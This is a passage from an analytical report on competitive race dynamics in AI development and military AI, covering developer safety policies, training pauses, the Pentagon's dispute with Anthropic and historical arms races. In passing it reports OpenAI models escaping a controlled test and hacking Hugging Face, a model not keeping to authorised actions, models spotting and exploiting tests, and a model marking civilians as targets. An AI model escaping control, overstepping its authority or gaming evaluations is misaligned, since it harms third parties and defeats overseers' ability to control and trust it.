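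The second step in the argument for a race was that much of the gain goes to whoever leads. These figures support a modest version of that claim, in which the leader can charge a high price for a few months and must then release something better. But Vercel's customers probably switch models faster than most. A bank that has spent a year getting a model through its legal and security checks will not replace it just because another scores slightly higher.

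### Computing power and staff

Developers need computing power for research as well as for customers. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. Safety work uses the same computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of computers, a team that had to monitor all its work would get about 17% less done.

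Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions, Yeni Şafak reports. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how much precautions slow Anthropic down.

Skilled staff are also scarce, but competition for them can push a company towards safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A company that loses researchers whenever it looks reckless has a commercial reason to be careful. But people who want to work on the most advanced models will also leave a company that falls behind.

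### Could a lead grow by itself?

A developer may gain less from a few months of high prices than from the chance that AI will speed up its research. By August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work, according to Fortune (2026). This is OpenAI's own measure, and an AI agent may produce much less in a day than a researcher does. In thezvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic has made self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

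Faster research makes a four-month lead more valuable because the leader gets more done in that time, but it doesn't make the lead longer. Suppose a new model makes its developer's research 50% faster, and a rival builds an equally good model four months later. In those four months the leader does six months' worth of research at the old speed, which puts the rival further behind in what its models can do. But the rival can now work 50% faster too, so it needs only four months to reach where the leader is now.

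The lead would grow only if something stopped the rival from following the same path, such as a lack of chips or the leader keeping its best model for its own use. It would shrink if the rival copied the leader's methods. Either way, a developer that expects research to accelerate has more reason to avoid being four months behind.

### Google after ChatGPT

Strong incentives don't prove that companies act on them. For that, the best evidence is a decision that changed when a rival did something.

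Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had developed a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public. Its managers told staff that a company of Google's size had more reputation to lose than a start-up. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in releasing AI and to shorten some reviews. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public that March.

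The technology had changed little in those four months, so competition is the most likely reason Google accepted more risk. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes, so Google may have acted partly because it now thought the risk was smaller. Google was also mostly worried about false or offensive answers, not a catastrophe.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

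In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to keep OpenAI's competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI revised its safety policy shortly after these reports, and that the revised policy relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews.

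A faster test isn't necessarily a worse one, but some dangers take time to find. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests. That makes it harder to believe that a few days of testing are enough. Still, the evidence that competition shortened the tests comes from people whom outsiders can't question.

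### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards that a model needs once it could help to cause severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the improvement of AI itself. The version of April 2025 has a section on what OpenAI may do if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on these conditions:

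- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

OpenAI's reason is that safeguards achieve less when people can use a comparable model without them. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by refusing the same help.

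This reasoning is much stronger for misuse by people than for a model that escapes its developer's control. A criminal needs only one unprotected model, so a second adds little danger. But two uncontrolled models can each cause a disaster, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's precautions less useful. The clause covers both cases, and only the condition about overall risk would stop OpenAI from applying it to uncontrolled models.

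OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's is weak. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless rival at 50. OpenAI could drop to 51 and still keep the promise. If every developer had the same clause, the most careless one would in effect set the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI's own staff would judge whether it was met. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

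The clause shows that OpenAI thought competition might change its standards and publicly prepared for that, but it is not evidence that competition has changed them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pausing development if its models were about to reach a new level of danger and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The commitment did not depend on what other developers were doing.

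Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed that commitment. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer stopped to work on safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

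Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises delays in some situations involving "highly capable" models. It roughly defines these as models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–24 pace, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant |
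| All its close competitors can make such an argument | It will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic promises to delay when its lead is large or its rivals are careful, which fits the race models well. However, it has made no commitment to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the most dangerous situation in those models.

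Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for the lack of government help. Some of the safeguards it might one day need were also more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had concluded that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

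A company without rivals would face the last problem too, but it could wait until the safeguards existed. Anthropic thinks waiting would do harm because rivals are close behind. So competition is a large part of the explanation even for the reasons that seem unrelated to it.

Anthropic's argument depends on it being more careful than whoever would take its place. That may be true, but every developer has reason to believe the same about itself. If they all do, each will conclude that the world is safer if its own work continues, and none will stop.

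Anthropic also changed the policy before the old promise had been tested, and states that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by a member of Anthropic's staff, points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The February decision shows competition weakening a promise about future models, not leading Anthropic to release a model it thought unsafe.

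### Companies that slowed down

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had never paused part of its development over safety before. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

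OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But smaller training runs and work on products continued during the pause, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the measures did not amount to a freeze on development. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks after announcing the pause. If thezvi is right about the third quarter, OpenAI gained ground on Anthropic in the same months. A leading company could also pause for two weeks without open-weight models catching up, because they trail the best closed models by four months.

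OpenAI went further in September. After more incidents, it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

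Anthropic had held back too. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

These cases refute the strongest version of the race argument, that no developer will slow down while a rival is close behind. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work without any assurance that Anthropic or Google would do the same. But the cases don't refute the weaker and more plausible version, that competition makes developers take less care than they otherwise would, because a company can stop work over a specific problem and still be moving too fast in general.

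The pauses also came when the danger was easy to see and the developer itself was likely to suffer harm. OpenAI's models had attacked a real company, which invited lawsuits, political attention and doubts about whether OpenAI could control its own systems. A model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, since few businesses want software that does things they have forbidden. In the race models, developers neglect dangers mainly where the harm would fall on others, and neither company has yet shown what it would do about a serious danger that outsiders couldn't see.

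OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level of danger, and OpenAI had decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. This requirement may also have helped to make OpenAI slow down, even though the same framework, as revised, lets it weaken safeguards in response to a careless rival.

### What developers fear and what they do

The last step of the race argument is that developers will advance even when they judge the risk too high. Two senior researchers have come close to admitting this while working for companies that were trying to build more capable models. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved the problems of alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,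 put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

This fits with developers feeling trapped, and Forlini quotes Pachocki calling for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. But Pachocki wrote "for much longer", so he may have thought the current pace was still acceptable. Hubinger believes Anthropic is doing its best, and someone who expects others to build the technology anyway may think it is most useful to work on its safety.

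If competition were all that kept AI developers from slowing down, they should welcome rules that bind all of them equally. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York politician and critic of the industry, complained that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory independent audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that wants regulation may still oppose a state bill because it is badly written or because the company would prefer a single national law. Even so, when a developer calls for restraint in public but resists it in state legislatures, there is reason to doubt that competition is the only thing stopping it from slowing down.

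### Does the market reward safety?

If businesses prefer models that follow instructions, protect data and don't cause scandals, competition would push developers towards safety. Anthropic talks more about AI's dangers than other developers do, and in one year the number of organisations spending at least $100,000 annually with it grew from fewer than 1,000 to almost 12,000. But those customers may have chosen it because its models write software well. Some customers also object to restrictions. The US Defense Department barred Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused to lift limits on military use.

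Competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. Anthropic hoped its first safety policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. GovAI counts 11 other companies with such policies. But the policies are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

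Investors can quickly punish a company for a mistake that damages its reputation. When an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard made a false claim about a space telescope in February 2023, the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Investors were reacting to a mistake that anyone could check, and one that suggested Google was falling behind OpenAI. Google still released Bard the following month.

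Liability could reach less visible harms, since courts can make a company pay for damage long after it happens. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing law is suited to AI. A victim may find it hard to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and the developer can share responsibility with the firm that built the application and the person who used it.

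Liability is also a limited deterrent to the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A disaster ten times larger than its assets threatens it no more than one that just bankrupts it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns its investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", after which nobody could collect damages. The market can therefore give developers good reasons to prevent embarrassing, traceable and moderately expensive accidents, but much weaker reasons to prevent rare and enormous ones.

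### How seriously do experts take competitive pressure?

Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in cautious terms. They write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals. They treat this as a market failure, in which developers have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace. For example, when someone puts a person's face into a fake sexual image, the harm falls on that person and not on the developer of the image model.

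For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states in a race release unsafe systems to gain an advantage.

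Experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, which put it level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics will cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate falls to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls by a smaller proportion, from 21.5% to 12%.

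The drop may mean experts think competitive pressure is easier to relieve than most other dangers. Saeri and colleagues warn that it may also reflect the high starting point, since a larger risk has further to fall. They didn't specify the precautions, so one expert may have imagined voluntary standards and another a treaty.

The survey also counts outcomes far less severe than human extinction as catastrophes, including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial threshold is less than a quarter of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field, and people who specialise in a danger may take it more seriously than others do. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Weapons and cyberattacks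 came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts.

Saeri and colleagues say their results are consistent with a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. The experts in their study assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose models, but judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to those risks. Airline passengers and medical patients similarly depend on the care that engineers and manufacturers take, but compulsory standards and liability make carelessness expensive for those companies. Saeri and colleagues think AI has few comparable rules so far.

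## Why do governments treat AI as a matter of national defence?

No higher authority restrains a government's rivals, so each government has to plan for what its rivals might do with AI that it doesn't have. International relations scholars have long studied this kind of problem, which they call the security dilemma.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state usually can't protect itself without threatening others, whereas a person can put bars on their windows without threatening the neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that could do this could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, which left Germany exposed whether or not Britain meant it any harm.

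In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway near the Persian border. It recommended building, because Britain would waste some money if both built but would be much worse off if only Russia did. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

The dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence. Suppose a state spends £100 million on forces that could attack its neighbour. If the neighbour can offset them with £50 million of defences, and each later response also costs half as much as the one before, the two states will never spend more than £200 million in total. But if each response has to cost 50% more than the last, the amount spent each time goes from £100 million to £150 million to £225 million, and keeps rising. An advantage for attack also gives a frightened government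 a reason to strike first in a crisis.

Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can matter more than the actual balance. In 1914 most European leaders thought that whoever moved first would win quickly, so they hurried to mobilise. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

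The dilemma also depends on whether other states can tell weapons for defence from weapons for attack. A fort can't cross a border, so a state that buys only forts shows that it is peaceful, and its neighbours get some warning if it starts to buy anything else. They can also agree to ban the weapons that are useful mainly for attack. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
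|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A milder dilemma: peaceful states can often all be safe |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with some warning | Doubly stable |

### Why AI is a hard case

AI belongs in the top row of the table because its military and civilian uses share the same chips, models and engineers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which also sell chatbots to the public. Jervis noted that a new railway alarmed neighbouring countries more if it had no commercial value, because then it could only be for war. A data centre nearly always has commercial value, and a satellite photograph can't show whether the computers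 inside are answering customers' questions or designing weapons.

AI also gives states less warning of a rival's new military capabilities. A state can detect a rival's bomber programme years before the bombers are ready, but the Pentagon wants to put new commercial AI models into military use within 30 days of their release. Jervis found that states tend to underestimate how threatening they look to others. American officials describe export controls on AI chips as a precaution, but China can see them as an attempt to hold it back.

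It is unclear whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and the answer probably differs from one use to another. A model that finds flaws in software helps both an attacker who wants to exploit them and an owner who wants to fix them. The attacker needs only one flaw that the owner has missed, but the owner can search the code before anyone else sees it. Cheap drones can overwhelm expensive air defences, but they can also stop an invader's tanks.

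Early judgments about whether new weapons favour attack or defence have often been wrong. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts first concluded that defence had gained the advantage, because $20,000 missiles could destroy tanks costing half a million dollars. Closer study of the war cast doubt on this, and in 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis declined to give a firm judgment.

### What militaries can do with AI now

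Some of the clearest public evidence that AI matters for national defence comes from hacking, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and patching flaws in software (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). There is no public evidence that AI could disable a well-defended military network during a war and keep it disabled, which would be much harder than breaking into a company's servers.

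In intelligence work, AI sorts through more images and signals than analysts could look at. The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, describes its Maven Smart System as a platform that combines data from sensors to detect objects in real time. The military has also used Claude in real operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that Claude played a part in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that it supported American operations in the Iran war. Neither account establishes what Claude contributed or whether the operations would have gone worse without it.

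Targeting and decision support systems go beyond finding things and recommend what to strike. The Pentagon plans AI agents that would help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This is still mostly a plan. In November 2026 the American testing firm Vals AI tested AI models on a simpler task, asking them to draw boxes around the military targets in computer-generated battlefield scenes. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses. In some scenes it also marked ambulances, medical staff and civilians.

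Vals then used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. American missiles reportedly hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, but the test is not evidence that AI helped choose the target. It also used commercial models, not versions that the military had adapted. The results do show that a model may readily pick targets but do it poorly.

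Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, have existed in simple forms for decades. Some drones, for example, circle until they detect an enemy radar and then dive into it. The planned scale is new. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that the US Army announced a $1 billion programme for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. People steer many drones of this kind by remote control, so a large order doesn't necessarily include many autonomous weapons. Swarms that coordinate their own attacks in a major war are still a projection.

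Logistics attracts less attention than other military uses of AI, though it was an early success. In 1991 an AI planning program called DART helped the US military schedule transport for the Gulf War. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $13.5 billion for "contested logistics" (delivering supplies under enemy attack), which covers much more than software.

Weapons research is the most speculative of these uses. One Pentagon project aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". AI may well produce a design in hours, but somebody still has to test and manufacture the weapon. The Senate Appropriations Committee concluded in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that American operations in 2026 had exposed thin stocks of munitions and too little industrial capacity. Better designs wouldn't fix either problem quickly.

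### Would a lead in superintelligence be decisive?

All of these uses could matter a great deal in a war without letting one state overpower every other. The larger claim is that superintelligence would give a state that power. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough for complete world domination.

The argument extends Good's intelligence explosion to war. The leading state uses its self-improving AI to invent weapons, hack its rivals' systems and defend itself, and it disarms them before they can catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the result to the Gulf War in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). The American-led coalition defeated a large Iraqi army with few losses because its technology was a couple of decades ahead. If AI made military research ten times faster, a state with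 a two-year lead could in principle gain a similar advantage.

Rendall and colleagues noted that espionage or copying could end the lead early. The leader would also have to turn its ideas into hardware, and faster research doesn't speed up shipbuilding by the same amount.

Nuclear weapons are the most serious difficulty. Iraq had none, but the states most likely to lose a race for superintelligence have them. Jervis argued that missiles on submarines give a state security because an attacker can't find all the submarines, and a single surviving one could destroy the attacker's cities. To disarm a nuclear rival, the leading state would need its new weapons to work almost perfectly the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. A superintelligence might make this possible, but nobody has shown how.

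The argument also assumes that the AI would obey the state that built it. If it didn't, that state would have endangered itself as well as its rivals.

The belief that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if it is false. Jervis thought the strongest driver of the security dilemma was the fear of what happens to a state that holds back while others don't. For anyone who holds this belief about superintelligence, that state would lose everything. A government that saw its rival about to win might attack first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's project that came close. If they are right, a state that races for a decisive advantage is likely to be attacked before it gets one.

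Nobody can rule the claim out, since no one has seen a superintelligence. But it holds only if an intelligence explosion happens fast, the leading country keeps its lead, it can manufacture quickly, it can get around nuclear retaliation, and the AI obeys it. Ordinary military uses of AI don't depend on any of these conditions, and they are reason enough for a defence ministry to want good AI.

### From theory to policy

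The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired, warned in its 2021 final report that America was not prepared "to defend or compete in the AI era". It wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. This doubt reflects the fourth step of the race argument, that no rival can be sure the others will hold back. But the commission wanted a clear public commitment that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

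In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI strategy titled "Winning the Race". Ford (2025) notes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the strategy treats dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. Its military measures include a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025). The strategy itself, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, includes both measures to cut regulation and investment in making AI systems more robust, controllable and understandable.

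The Pentagon's own strategy is blunter. Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, signed it on 9 January 2026. In the memorandum, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, in which "speed wins". Hegseth ordered:

- seven "pace-setting" projects, with the first demonstrations within six months;
- use of the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, as a main criterion for buying them;
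- a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law;
- contract terms that let the military put AI to "any lawful use".

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers will read "alignment" as keeping AI under human control, but Hegseth didn't define it. He may have meant agreement among officials, since the surrounding lines are about how quickly the department adopts AI. Either way, he had decided in advance that delay was the greater danger. Like the railway memorandum, his text doesn't discuss what would happen if both sides moved more slowly.

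Funding has lagged. The administration asked for about $1.45 trillion for defence in the 2027 financial year. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that this includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, together about 7% of the total. According to Military Times, about $16.9 billion of the drone money would buy unmanned systems and almost as much, $14.4 billion, would pay for defences against them.

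Both sums depend on a $350 billion package that Congress had not approved by mid-October. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* reports that the House had proposed only $60 billion, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts. The Senate committee's alternative includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. Hegseth also requested roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems. MeriTalk counts that request as part of the $350 billion package, while Military Times treats it as separate from the $53.6 billion, so adding the two may count the same money twice.

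China's documents describe a similar ambition. The State Council's 2017 plan for a new generation of AI aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry and science, but it also calls for AI to support military command, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. Chinese strategists think warfare has moved from mechanised to "informatized", with networks linking forces, and is becoming "intelligentized", with AI helping to plan and fight. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as approaching.

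China's official defence budget for 2026 is about 1.9 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion). Outside estimates are higher, and the government doesn't publish a figure for military AI. American planners therefore have to guess how much China spends on it, and Jervis expected states in that position to assume the worst. Chinese strategists can read the American documents but will hardly be reassured by them, so each side can cite the other's plans as the reason for its own.

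### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The military was already running Claude on classified systems when Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses, fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop these limits, and it refused. On 3 March he declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and barred its products from Pentagon contracts.

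The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, Anthropic had said that one possible operation would break its terms, and officials feared that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. Michael argued more simply on television that the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons, so a product they can't use to develop weapons is a risk to them.

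Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. In court, the company argued that Hegseth was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had also fixed the refusals the government complained about, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery.

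Hegseth had used two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation under one of them "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026) and held that it was unlawful retaliation. That law concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The other covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. The majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm, and that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent.

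The exclusion therefore remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. By September it expected to move all its classified work to other models within weeks, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

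Other developers have limits too. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". So the Pentagon apparently objects less to such limits than to who interprets them. OpenAI says companies should help inform decisions about military use but not make them alone.

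The dispute shows that a government can put pressure on a developer that an ordinary customer can't. A business that disliked Anthropic's terms would buy from someone else, but the Pentagon could also forbid its contractors to use Claude on Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the Pentagon could now do the same to other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. A smaller company might have given in. The dispute was about how the military may use a finished model, so it reveals little about whether defence demand makes developers build new ones faster.

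### Why soldiers want AI that works

The Pentagon's complaint about Claude was about reliability. An army that can't predict what a system will do can't plan around it, and its own troops may be the first to suffer. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which could identify and engage aircraft largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. Such incidents give commanders good reason to ask for more testing.

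Military buyers could therefore push developers towards safer systems, as a careful bank or hospital might. But they are more likely to do so to prevent failures that hurt their own side than to prevent mistakes that kill foreign civilians, which may be harder to detect and easier to deny. They also test much of their equipment in secret, so outsiders can't check the results.

Moving quickly also makes thorough testing harder. Hegseth's strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". Some of those procedures may well be pointless, but good testing takes time. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. At 100 realistic trials a day, these would take all 30 days that Hegseth allows between a model's release and its deployment, and a single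 failure would require more trials.

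## What happened in earlier races for powerful technologies?

Fear of a rival led the United States to start its atomic bomb project, and later to build hydrogen bombs and large numbers of missiles. Germany turned out to be far behind on the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union far behind on missiles, but the United States continued both programs after its officials knew this. Governments and scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work while they still had competitors, mostly when they expected to lose little by stopping.

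### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis soon warned that Germany might turn the discovery into a weapon. Their warnings led to the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, joined it in 1944. According to Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, he said in an interview that he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

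Germany was far from having an atomic bomb. Its army had decided in 1942 that one would come too late to affect the war. Rotblat came to suspect that Germany wasn't close, because the work was taking even the Americans so long. But he stayed, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

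Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay on leaving the project, lists their reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

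Rotblat could not even set an example by leaving, because the intelligence chief forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying, and the chief kept to this order even after Rotblat showed that the file was false.

Rivalry with Germany therefore does much more to explain why the project began than why it continued. Similarly, an AI company that started out to get ahead of a careless rival could keep going after that rival dropped out, because it would still have customers, investors and curious researchers.

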